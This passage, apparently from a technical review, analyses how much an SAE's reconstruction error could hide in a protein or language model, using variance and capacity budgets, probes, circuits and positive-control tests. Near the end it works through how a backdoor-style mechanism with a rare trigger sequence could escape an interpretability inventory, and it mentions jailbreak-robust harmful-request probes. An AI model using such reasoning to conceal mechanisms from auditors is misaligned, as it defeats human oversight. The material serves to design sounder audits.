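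$$2z(\lambda-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e})$$

This is a reduction only if the error extends more than $\lambda$ along $\mathbf{w}$. Even with unlimited width, where a feature could point straight along any remaining error, reducing an error shorter than $\lambda$ would not lower the loss, so weak signals can stay in the remainder. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so this can't explain the constant that Gao and colleagues found.

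### Curved and multidimensional features

An SAE gives each feature one direction, but some concepts may need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed only in a day, temperature, age or colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving an activation from the "Wednesday" region to the "Thursday" region changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model uses this geometry.

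Suppose a protein model stored a residue's position around a helix as a point on a circle. An SAE that can use only one feature for this concept has to cover the circle with separate directions, and each point gets the nearest one:

| Features around the circle | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |

Four features are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly if the SAE can use two at once, so the error comes from the sparsity limit as well as the curvature.

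Surfaces with more dimensions take many more features to cover. With one active feature per input, the squared error on a sphere-like surface of dimension $D$ falls roughly as $n^{-2/D}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Halving the error on a ten-dimensional surface takes about 32 times as many features, so the error could easily look constant over the widths researchers can practically train.

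Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In layers where activations were more curved, widening the dictionary reduced error less. Curvature and the number of dimensions tend to rise together in these models, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where the two varied independently. On surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and dimension alone for 23%.

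The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 features at once. A curved surface can span more dimensions than it has locally, so part of the curvature effect might disappear with more active features. The largest artificial dictionary also had only 4,096 features.

The evidence for a curvature-related constant in Gemma itself is weaker. Zaher and colleagues could estimate the constant at only three layers in each model. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and dimension had a higher constant. If the layers were ordered at random, this match would occur in both models about once in 36 times. Any other property that varies across the layers in the same order would also match equally well.

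Curved features could also keep an SAE from learning rare ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled an SAE as dividing a fixed number of dictionary entries among concepts. If splitting a common manifold more finely keeps reducing the error, another entry for that manifold can reduce it more than an entry for a rare concept. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million distinct concepts.

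We don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. It depends on how common each concept is and what shape the manifolds have, and Michaud and colleagues don't know either of these. They also found that SAEs stopped subdividing a toy manifold early when its strength varied as well as its direction. The simulation is still a good reason not to use a dictionary's width to infer how many concepts it covers.

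A concept that a model represents as a curved manifold can be hard to find even if the SAE reconstructs it well. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often spread a manifold over many features, some specific to a narrow range of values and others redundant. A researcher searching for "temperature" might see only scattered features for particular temperatures, or features with no clear label. No measure of reconstruction error would detect this problem, because it lies in the list of features. Bhalla and colleagues could recover many of these groups by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

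### Dense signals and noise

Some signals, such as a residue's place in the chain and its degree of burial, are relevant at almost every position. An SAE has only a few active features at each position, and a feature for such a signal would be one of them nearly everywhere, so the SAE might leave the signal out. If the signal had a direction mostly to itself, a linear map would recover it easily, and it would count as linear error.

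Engels and colleagues found indirect evidence for a remainder of this kind. When they extrapolated total FVU to very wide dictionaries, it levelled off above nonlinear FVU, which stayed flat. The gap would be linear error that wider dictionaries don't remove, although its size depends on the extrapolation.

SAEs do learn some dense signals. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. They removed the subspace spanned by these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense features. Removing an equally large set of sparse features didn't have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model. Some track position in a sentence or paragraph, and others relate to how uncertain the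 model is about the next token.

Many of these features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so it takes two dictionary entries to represent one dense line. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small separate channel for dense signals. Delisle and Tan's bypass for the first principal component is a one-dimensional version of this.

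The unexplained part is unlikely to be only noise, which would be the least worrying possibility because noise contains no concepts to miss. Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improves predictions, which wouldn't happen if the error were noise that the model ignores. The error may improve them by restoring information that the SAE left out, or by cancelling mistakes that the SAE put into the reconstruction. Only the first would mean that the inventory is missing something, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

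### What shrinks the remainder

Training an SAE on a narrower subject is one of the most effective ways to reduce its error on that subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance on clinical text than the general Gemma Scope SAEs and also recovered more of the model's loss. The score ignores constant errors, so the gain isn't just from learning the average clinical activation. Some of it could come from learning the repetitive format of exam questions, which the general SAEs' training rewarded less.

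The same work repeated the linear–nonlinear split. The medical SAEs left a smaller total error, and a linear map could predict less of it, which suggests they had learned linear features that the general SAEs missed. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes the nonlinear remainder as smaller too, but reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. Since nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance, a higher value means more nonlinear error in absolute terms. Specialised training evidently removed linear error but doesn't seem to have reduced the nonlinear part.

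A second SAE can achieve something similar without replacing the first. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) froze a general SAE, ran it on specialist text and trained a small SAE to predict its errors. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. The second SAE had 1,024 features and added about five active features per token to the original 50 or so.

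| Model | Text | Unexplained, first SAE | Unexplained, both SAEs | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 0.17 |
| | Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 2.66 |
| | UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0.21 |
| | Russian | 34.3% | 28.7% | 0.13 |
| | UN debates | 33.2% | 24.4% | 0.11 |

Qwen's first SAE was trained on educational web text. Adding a second SAE with 1,024 features removed half the unexplained variance on Russian text but changed explained variance on general text by less than half a percentage point. A score on general text can therefore stay almost the same whether or not the dictionary covers a specialist subject.

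The gain comes mainly from adding features trained on the subject rather than from using the error as the training target. When Koriagin and colleagues added the same number of randomly initialised features to the original SAE and trained only those, explained variance on the UN debates was also 77.4%, with slightly more active features. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised explained variance there to 85.0% but lowered it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. The small second SAE therefore missed a good deal that could be learned.

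These results are strong evidence that missing features make up a substantial part of the error on specialist inputs. In Dorrell's tests, real SAEs met the mathematical conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data but increasingly failed them on data less like it. The contents of the unexplained part therefore depend on the inputs as well as on the model and the SAE.

### Limits of transfer to biology and vision

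No one appears to have published the linear–nonlinear split for a protein, genomic or vision model. All the figures above for linear and nonlinear error come from language models, mostly Gemma 2.

Outside language models, the evidence is strongest for the role of specialised training. The shared CLIP dictionary that reconstructed birds badly was trained on few bird images, and the dictionaries trained only on birds did much better. A general protein SAE could similarly miss features for a small protein family, though nobody has measured how much of its error these missing features account for.

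The 3–5% gain from a better encoder is less likely to transfer. The main Gemma dictionaries in Engels and colleagues' experiments use about 60 active features for activations with thousands of dimensions, whereas some SAEs for ESM-2 8M have more active features than the activation has dimensions. Sparsity hardly constrains those SAEs, so their remaining error is more likely to come from the encoder or from incomplete training. The sequential encoder's results on vision models also give reason to expect a different figure.

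Curved features may be more important in biology, because many molecular properties, such as angles and distances, are continuous. That is only a plausible guess until someone measures how much error curved features cause.

Repeating the split on protein and vision models would also require changing the procedure. Dropping the first 200 positions would discard most of a 300-residue protein, so it makes more sense to drop only the special tokens. The proteins used to fit the linear map should come from different families than those used to test it, because related proteins have similar activations. In DINOv2, a few outlier patches account for most of the variance and would dominate the least-squares fit, so a researcher should also run the split without them.

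Biohub's ESMC release is the best place to start, because it has dictionaries of enough different widths at a fixed sparsity to test whether nonlinear error stays constant as width grows. The published SAEs for Evo 2, Geneformer and scGPT have a single width and sparsity at each layer, so a researcher could split their error but would need to train more SAEs to see how each part changes with width.

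## Estimating how much a capability could hide in the unexplained part

An SAE with an FVU of 0.15 explains 85% of the variance in a model's activations, but what it misses may still be important. Variance depends on how far a signal moves the activations on average, so a signal that is almost always off contributes very little, however much information it carries to later layers when it is on.

### The variance budget

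Take a yes-or-no feature that is on at a fraction $p$ of positions and, when on, adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation. It contributes a variance of

$$p(1-p)a^2$$

Suppose the activations have 1,280 dimensions, as in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, and each dimension has a variance of 1. A feature that is on at one residue in 10,000 with a strength of 5 contributes 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 25 ≈ 0.0025 to a total variance of 1,280, or about two millionths. If an SAE missed this feature completely, the SAE's FVU would change only in the sixth decimal place.

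Later layers could still read the feature easily. Along its direction, the rest of the activation varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the feature stands out by five standard deviations. If that variation is roughly bell-shaped, a linear readout with a threshold of 4 detects 84 of the 100 occurrences in a million residues and gives about 32 false positives.

An FVU of 0.15 leaves 0.15 × 1,280 = 192 units of variance unexplained, which is room for up to 192/0.0025 ≈ 77,000 such features. This figure assumes that the error consists entirely of missing features, whereas Engels and colleagues attribute only part of it to features that a wider dictionary would learn. If missing features made up a third of the error, the maximum would fall to about 26,000. Computing and using each feature also takes weights. ESM-2 650M has about 169,000 MLP neurons in total, so 77,000 hidden features with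 a neuron each would take up almost half of them. Features can share neurons, but that many would still use a lot of the model's capacity.

The calculation also needs to use content FVU rather than total FVU. For Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, using total FVU would make the budget more than 800 times too small, because a massive activation inflates the total variance without making other directions noisier.

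### Interference and the capacity bound

The variance budget ignores interference between signals. It suggests that a hundred times as many features would fit if each were a hundred times rarer, but a readout would then face far more background positions for every true occurrence, and false alarms would swamp it. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel takes this into account. If the hidden signal has variance $S$ in each of $d$ dimensions and the background has variance $N$, with a Gaussian distribution, the signal can carry at most

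$$C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per position. With $S$ = 0.15 and everything the SAE does reconstruct as background, $N$ = 0.85 and $C$ ≈ 150 bits. A feature that is on at one position in 10,000 carries 0.0015 bits per position on average, so at most about 102,000 independent ones could be read reliably.

| Feature is on at | Room by variance, at strength 5 | Limit by capacity |
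|---|---|---|
| 1 position in 100 | 780 | 1,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 77,000 | 102,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.7 million | 7.0 million |

In the last row, the capacity limit is lower than the variance budget, so a strength of 5 is no longer enough. Raising the strength to 6 makes the readout about as reliable as in the row above but lowers the variance budget to 5.3 million. Interference therefore lowers the budget for rare features without making it small.

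The capacity bound is much too loose to be reassuring. Specifying an amino acid takes only 4.3 bits and specifying whether a protein is a toxin takes one, while the bound allows 150 bits at every residue. Even an FVU of 0.001, better than almost any honestly measured score for a sparse dictionary, would leave room for about 500 of the features in the middle row. The limit could also be higher than the formula gives, because later layers receive the whole activation and may be able to estimate and subtract part of the background. If they could reduce the background to a variance of 0.01 per dimension, the capacity would rise from 150 to 2,560 bits.

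### Why squared error leaves rare and weak features until last

Squared-error training favours common and strong features, so an SAE is more likely to leave out rare and weak ones. This makes the room for hidden features matter more than if the omissions were random. Adding a dictionary entry for a missing feature can lower the mean squared error by at most about $pa^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of positions where the feature is on and $a$ is its strength. For a feature that is on at 1% of positions with a strength of 3, this maximum is 0.09, which is 36 times that of the feature in the example above. Halving a feature's strength cuts the maximum to a quarter. In a TopK SAE, a weak feature must also displace a stronger one to be among the $k$ active entries.

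Rare features are slow to learn even when the dictionary has space for them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, show that the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. Under plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary therefore takes at least R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the frequency of the most common feature divided by that of the rarest. With 16,384 features whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, R is 16,384. Under simplified assumptions, Adam, the optimiser in many common SAE recipes, reduces this lower bound to 128.

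Vafaii and colleagues' method divides out the effect of frequency. On artificial data, it beat the other methods they tested at detecting the rarest quarter of the features. On Gemma-2-2B, a classifier using the single best feature from their SAE was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of text. The method also changes how the SAE chooses features for each input, so rare features may not account for the whole gain. A better optimiser also can't recover features that are missing from the training data. Training used 50 million tokens, in which a feature that is on once in 10 million tokens appears about five times.

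Researchers can count the missing features in artificial data because they know which ones they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200. The rarest features were active in about three in a million samples and the most common in about six in a hundred. The SAEs had 3,200 entries and the correct number of active features. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

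This is possible because the rarer half of the features in that set-up, about 1,600, together carry only about 0.7% of the variance. An SAE could miss all of them and still have an FVU below 0.01. The test is harsher than most real cases, because 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Rarity is only part of the problem. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200 while explaining 67% of the variance.

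Training can also drop the least valuable features instead of representing all of them a little worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a network to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature's error counting 10% less than the previous one's. The network dropped the last 10 features, which together had about 7% of the loss weight, and represented the other 22 well. This was a toy model and not an SAE, but like an SAE, it was trained to minimise squared error with limited capacity.

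"Rare" here means rare in the SAE's training data. In Dorrell's tests of SAEs trained on web text, the clearest signs of missing structure came from features that responded to whitespace in computer code and to formatting or individual bytes in web text. Whitespace is common in code, so a feature can appear often in the data someone examines and still have been too rare in the training data for the SAE to learn.

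### The loss budget

Added loss is also an average, so the same arithmetic applies. If splicing in the reconstruction destroys a capability that was worth $g$ nats on a fraction $q$ of inputs, it adds $qg$ nats to the mean. A capability worth 2 nats makes the correct answer about seven times more probable. If it matters on one input in 100,000, losing it adds 0.00002 nats, which would be too small to show up in the rounded losses that most papers report. Setlur and colleagues' SAE adds 0.027 nats at layer 4 of ESM-2 8M, which is as much as losing 1,350 such capabilities would add.

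Like the variance budget, this is only a limit, and most of the 0.027 nats probably comes from slightly worse predictions at many residues. But an added loss near zero isn't a safe limit, because a reconstruction can improve some predictions, as ScopeSAE's did, and those gains can cancel out losses elsewhere.

The test set may contain no relevant inputs. Parsan and colleagues measured added loss on 10,000 proteins. A random sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing no example of something that occurs once in 100,000 proteins. A capability that no test input requires doesn't affect the added loss, however large the sample. Neither does knowledge that the model's own output doesn't use, such as a property that only a separate classifier would read from the activations.

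### Probes on activations, features and reconstructions

The budgets show what the error could contain. To test whether SAEs actually lose usable information, researchers train probes for a known concept on the original activations and compare them with probes trained on what the SAE provides.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, ran this comparison on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, each a linear direction, as SAEs assume. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 entries because, in their view, SAEs for real language models always have fewer entries than the model has features. At least three-quarters of the features therefore had no entry of their own. Even on the features that the entries matched best, the best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent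 features. The two averages cover somewhat different features, but the information was clearly present in linear form, and the SAEs recovered it less well than logistic regression did.

The SAEs that chose their features one at a time explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more variance and matched the features even less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations. So neither explained nor unexplained variance measures how many features an SAE found or missed.

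The largest comparison on real models had a similar result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used five standard methods to train probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token. They also trained SAE probes on up to 128 SAE features, chosen for how much they differed between the two answers. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved performance when the probe with the best validation score was selected for each task. With plenty of data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

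Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when data was poor. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels and test text unlike the training text, but found no consistent advantage in any of them. SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. Taking each feature's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

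An inventory can mislead someone who tests it on the wrong inputs. For example, one feature identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French. The feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all.

These results don't establish that the missing information was in the reconstruction error. A probe limited to 128 features leaves out nearly all of a dictionary with up to a million, so the concept could be spread over the rest. Widening the dictionary made little difference to probe performance, but allowing more active features per token improved it, so performance seems to be limited partly by how much information each token's code can hold. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor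 guide to performance on tasks that people care about.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this more directly. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and unseen jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). A linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse on the new data than the probe on the activations.

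Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which avoids having to choose features. On test data like the training data, its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of the probe on the activations. But on the new datasets and jailbreaks it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when they had trained the SAE further on chat data. An AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%.

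Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. That is the most natural reading, but the probe trained on the reconstructions may instead have learned a different rule that happened not to generalize to new jailbreaks. Applying the original probe separately to the reconstruction and the error would help distinguish these explanations. The team found the results disheartening and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of them and similar findings elsewhere.

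Evidence from a protein model points the other way. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, predicted how well mutated versions of five proteins work from between 8 and 384 measured examples. Linear probes on SAE features beat those based on ESM-2 itself in 58% of their tests and did about as well in the others. In the tests where training and test examples came from the same random pool, the average correlation with the measurements was:

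| Training examples | SAE features | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The features can't contain more information than the activations the SAE computes them from. They can make it easier to learn from a few examples, which is consistent with the lead narrowing at 384 examples. Tsui and colleagues also trained a separate SAE for each set of measurements, on relatives of the protein in question, so rarity wasn't a problem. Their result is good evidence that a specialised SAE can keep what matters about its own protein family, but much weaker evidence about a general inventory.

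Someone could also train a probe on the error alone, but its success would not by itself show that the features miss the concept. Because of shrinkage, the error can contain a scaled-down copy of everything in the activation, including concepts that the features represent well. The result is more informative if a probe can detect the concept from the error but not from the reconstruction or the features.

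### Error terms in circuits

Probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) included the SAEs' reconstruction errors when they traced how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject. They trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and treated each feature and each error at each position as one part of the computation. They measured a part's importance by estimating how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if that part took the value it has in a sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, or the reverse. The important parts and the connections between them form a circuit.

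Fewer than 100 parts explained most of the model's performance. The reconstruction errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm, probably because each output is only one contribution to the residual stream.

The share of a circuit's effect that passes through errors is therefore not the same as the errors' share of the variance, and Marks and colleagues noticed that the share of the effect tended to be smaller when the SAEs were better. But because an error is a whole vector and a feature is a single number, one important error could represent many missing features or just one. Removing errors at every layer also pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, so some of the disruption would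 come from the intervention rather than from missing information about verbs.

Researchers can also trace circuits without SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the same grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B using the neurons inside its MLPs. With a better method for scoring importance, about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Neurons describe the inside of an MLP exactly, so there is no error term there that could hide a capability, although a single neuron may be harder to interpret than an SAE feature.

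### The argument from breadth

The budgets are for single features, but a broad capability needs many. To design a working enzyme, a model would have to represent folds, active sites, charges and how distant residues depend on each other. It would compute these over several layers and use most of them for other proteins too. An SAE would have to miss all of these parts for the inventory to contain no sign of the capability.

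If a capability has $m$ parts and the SAE finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of them is

$$(1-r)^m$$

Even at a recovery rate of 8%, as in the worse results on artificial data, an SAE would miss every part of a 50-part capability only 1.5% of the time. With 5 parts, that rises to 66%.

The circuits found by Marks and colleagues support the argument in two ways. First, removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance even when every error was left in place, so the errors mattered but could not produce the behaviour by themselves. Second, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause ("the athlete that the managers like does") and across a prepositional phrase ("the secretaries near the cars have") overlapped substantially, as one would expect if the model reuses its parts. However, agreement is an easy case,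 because it comes up in almost every sentence and training therefore strongly favours an SAE that learns its parts.

The independence assumption is weaker for less common abilities. If a capability matters only for one family of viruses, its parts may all be rare in the SAE's training data, so the SAE could miss them together. Engels and colleagues found that narrow and wide SAEs have large errors on mostly the same tokens, which also suggests that misses cluster. A capability with fifty parts might then be little easier to detect than one with two or three.

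Finding some of a capability's parts also doesn't mean recognising the capability. The parts most likely to appear in an inventory are widely reused ones, such as "hydrophobic stretch" or "metal-binding residue", which a reader would expect in any protein model, whether or not it could design an enzyme. The argument from breadth is therefore strongest against the idea that a common ability with many parts could work entirely within the error. It requires SAEs on the layers where the parts occur and training data that often activates those parts.

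This estimate can miss a mechanism with a narrow trigger. Suppose a model has been trained to behave differently when one particular sequence appears. It needs a detector for the sequence, but the response can use ordinary features already in the inventory. If the detector is on once in a million positions with a strength of 10, it adds less than a ten-millionth of the variance in the 1,280-dimensional example, and leaving it out adds no loss on test data without the sequence. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons suggest that even an everyday behaviour can depend on a small mechanism. However, they kept all the other neurons at their average values for similar sentences, so those neurons still supplied whatever the sentences had in common.

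The argument also doesn't apply to a compact readout, because part of the capability is outside the model. Guntoro and colleagues' linear probe for antibiotic resistance genes needs only one weight for each of Evo 2's 4,096 dimensions, plus an offset. Evo 2 may never combine the information in that way when it predicts DNA, so it may have no resistance circuit to find. The probe only needs the activation to preserve the relevant differences, which can be in the reconstruction error as easily as in the features.

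## Testing what an inventory would have missed and wording a claim of absence

The variance budget leaves room for thousands of hidden features, but it doesn't show how often a search of a particular inventory would miss a concept that the model has. Researchers can estimate this with positive controls, which are concepts they already know to be in the model. Failing to find the target gives a claim of absence some support if the same search finds nearly all the controls, but little if it misses half of them.

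A full test has eight steps:

1. Choose positive controls that resemble the target, especially in how often they occur and how complex they are.
2. Train a probe for each control on the model's activations to confirm that the model has the concept.
3. Ask someone who doesn't know which concepts are controls to search the inventory for all of them and for the target.
4. Plot the share of controls found against their frequency.
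5. Widen the dictionary and search again.
6. Retrain the SAE with new random seeds.
7. Retrain it on data in which the target would appear.
8. Probe the activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error for the target.

The controls should go through steps 5 to 7 with the target. Otherwise, the detection rate applies to a different search from the one that failed to find the target.

### Choosing and confirming the controls

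Suppose nickel-binding sites make up one residue in 100,000 of an SAE's training data, and someone wants to claim that the protein model doesn't represent them. Binding sites for other rarely bound metals would be better controls than glycine or transmembrane helices. Finding features for those two would help little, because both are far more common and glycine is also much simpler.

Ideally, the controls should also have the same geometry as the target. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE is biased towards concepts organised in a particular way in activation space. A search could therefore find every control and still miss a target that is organised differently. Nobody knows the geometry of a concept they haven't found, but using more than one type of SAE reduces the risk of missing it.

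Each control needs a probe that succeeds on held-out data. Closely matched negative examples, like those Guntoro and colleagues used, help keep a probe from relying on a shortcut. A probe can also fail because its labels are bad. Guntoro and colleagues' probe for resistance reached an AUC of only 0.599 on DNA generated by Evo 1.5, an earlier genomic model. But the labels described the prompts, and the generated DNA may not have had the labelled function.

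Dropping the controls that fail this test biases the remaining controls towards concepts that the model represents clearly, so their detection rate probably overestimates the chance of detecting a target that the model represents faintly.

### Searching blind

Someone who knows that a concept is in the model will search harder for it and accept a weaker match. The searcher should get a shuffled list that includes controls, the target, and decoys such as random sets of residues. The rule for what counts as a match should be fixed beforehand. The decoys show how often the search finds something that isn't there.

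A feature should also pass its test on data that wasn't used to find it. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues applied this rule in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a model of data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. They looked for candidate features in one set of events and tested them on another, after matching the events on brightness and other properties that might mislead them. Only a few of the SAE's 1,024 features passed.

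Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' SAE also missed concepts, even though it explained 99.4% of the variance and splicing it in changed the predicted direction of a neutrino by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° when the mean activation was used instead. No feature passed the test for whether an event was compact or elongated, although linear probes explained 46–65% of the variation in measures of event shape. No feature for depth in the detector passed at the final layer either, while an SAE for layer 2 had one with an AUC of 0.986. The researchers conclude that a concept's absence from one dictionary doesn't imply its absence from the model.

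### Board games with known concepts

Board games allow a large test with positive controls, because the rules determine exactly what is on the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained on lists of chess and Othello moves. The concepts they tested were the 768 combinations of piece type and square in chess, such as "a white knight on f3", and the 128 in Othello.

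They scored the SAEs in two ways. Coverage takes the F1 of the best single feature for each concept and averages over concepts. Board reconstruction lets several features contribute: it predicts a piece on a square whenever any feature with at least 95% precision for that concept is active, and the score is the F1 of the predicted board. The best results were:

| Game and score | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe | SAE on a model with random weights |
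|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The probes confirm that the models represent nearly all of these concepts. Most of the information is in the SAE features too, but it is spread across features that each respond to a piece only in some positions. Someone looking for a single feature per concept would therefore miss much of what the inventory contains. The random-weight column, like InterPLM's similar control, shows that the features depend on what the model learned.

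Standard scores didn't predict coverage well. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on loss recovered at the same sparsity, but the wider ones had better coverage. The test is less informative about rare concepts. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, so the average chess concept is true in up to 4% of positions, making it thousands of times more common than the nickel sites.

A search can also look for groups of features, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They started with the feature that best matched a labelled attribute, set aside the images it accounted for, and kept adding features that matched the remaining images until F1 stopped improving. The attribute counts as present if any feature in the group is active. Groups consistently matched attributes better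 than single features did. The method works for a concept that the SAE has split into subtypes, but not for one that two features identify only in combination.

### What a detection rate allows

Say the search finds 48 of 60 controls. The miss rate is 12/60 = 20%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for the true miss rate, where $\hat{m}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of controls and $z$ is 1.96:

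$$\frac{\hat{m}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{m}(1-\hat{m})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{m}$ = 0.2 and $n$ = 60, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. This calculation assumes that the controls are independent draws from one population of concepts, so the interval applies only to targets that could have come from the same population. Twenty binding sites from one protein family would provide much less information than twenty from different families, because the SAE might find or miss them together.

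Breaking the result down by frequency can change the conclusion:

| Frequency of the controls | Found | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 residue in 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0–16% |
| About 1 in 10,000 | 18 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |
| About 1 in 100,000 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% |

The last row applies to the nickel sites. Using the overall miss rate of 20% would greatly overstate the search's sensitivity to such a rare target.

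An inventory that finds every control can still have a miss rate above zero. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of finding all $n$ controls is $(1-m)^n$. This falls below 5% once $m$ exceeds about $3/n$, so zero misses in 60 controls is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 controls without a miss.

The miss rate is also not the probability that the model has the target. If that probability was $\pi$ before the search, and the search never reports a feature for a concept that the model lacks, then after finding nothing it is

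$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + 1-\pi}$$

With a miss rate of 20%, a failed search lowers a 50% prior probability that the model represents a concept to 17%, but lowers a 90% prior only to 64%. With a miss rate of 50%, the same priors fall to 33% and 82%. A failed search is therefore weak evidence against a concept that there was strong reason to expect the model to learn.

### Frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

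Templeton and colleagues plotted such a curve for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They chose 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated how often each concept's name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data, then checked whether each of three dictionaries had a feature for that concept.

Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a feature was similar in all four categories, slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of working features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of working features, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a feature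 nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

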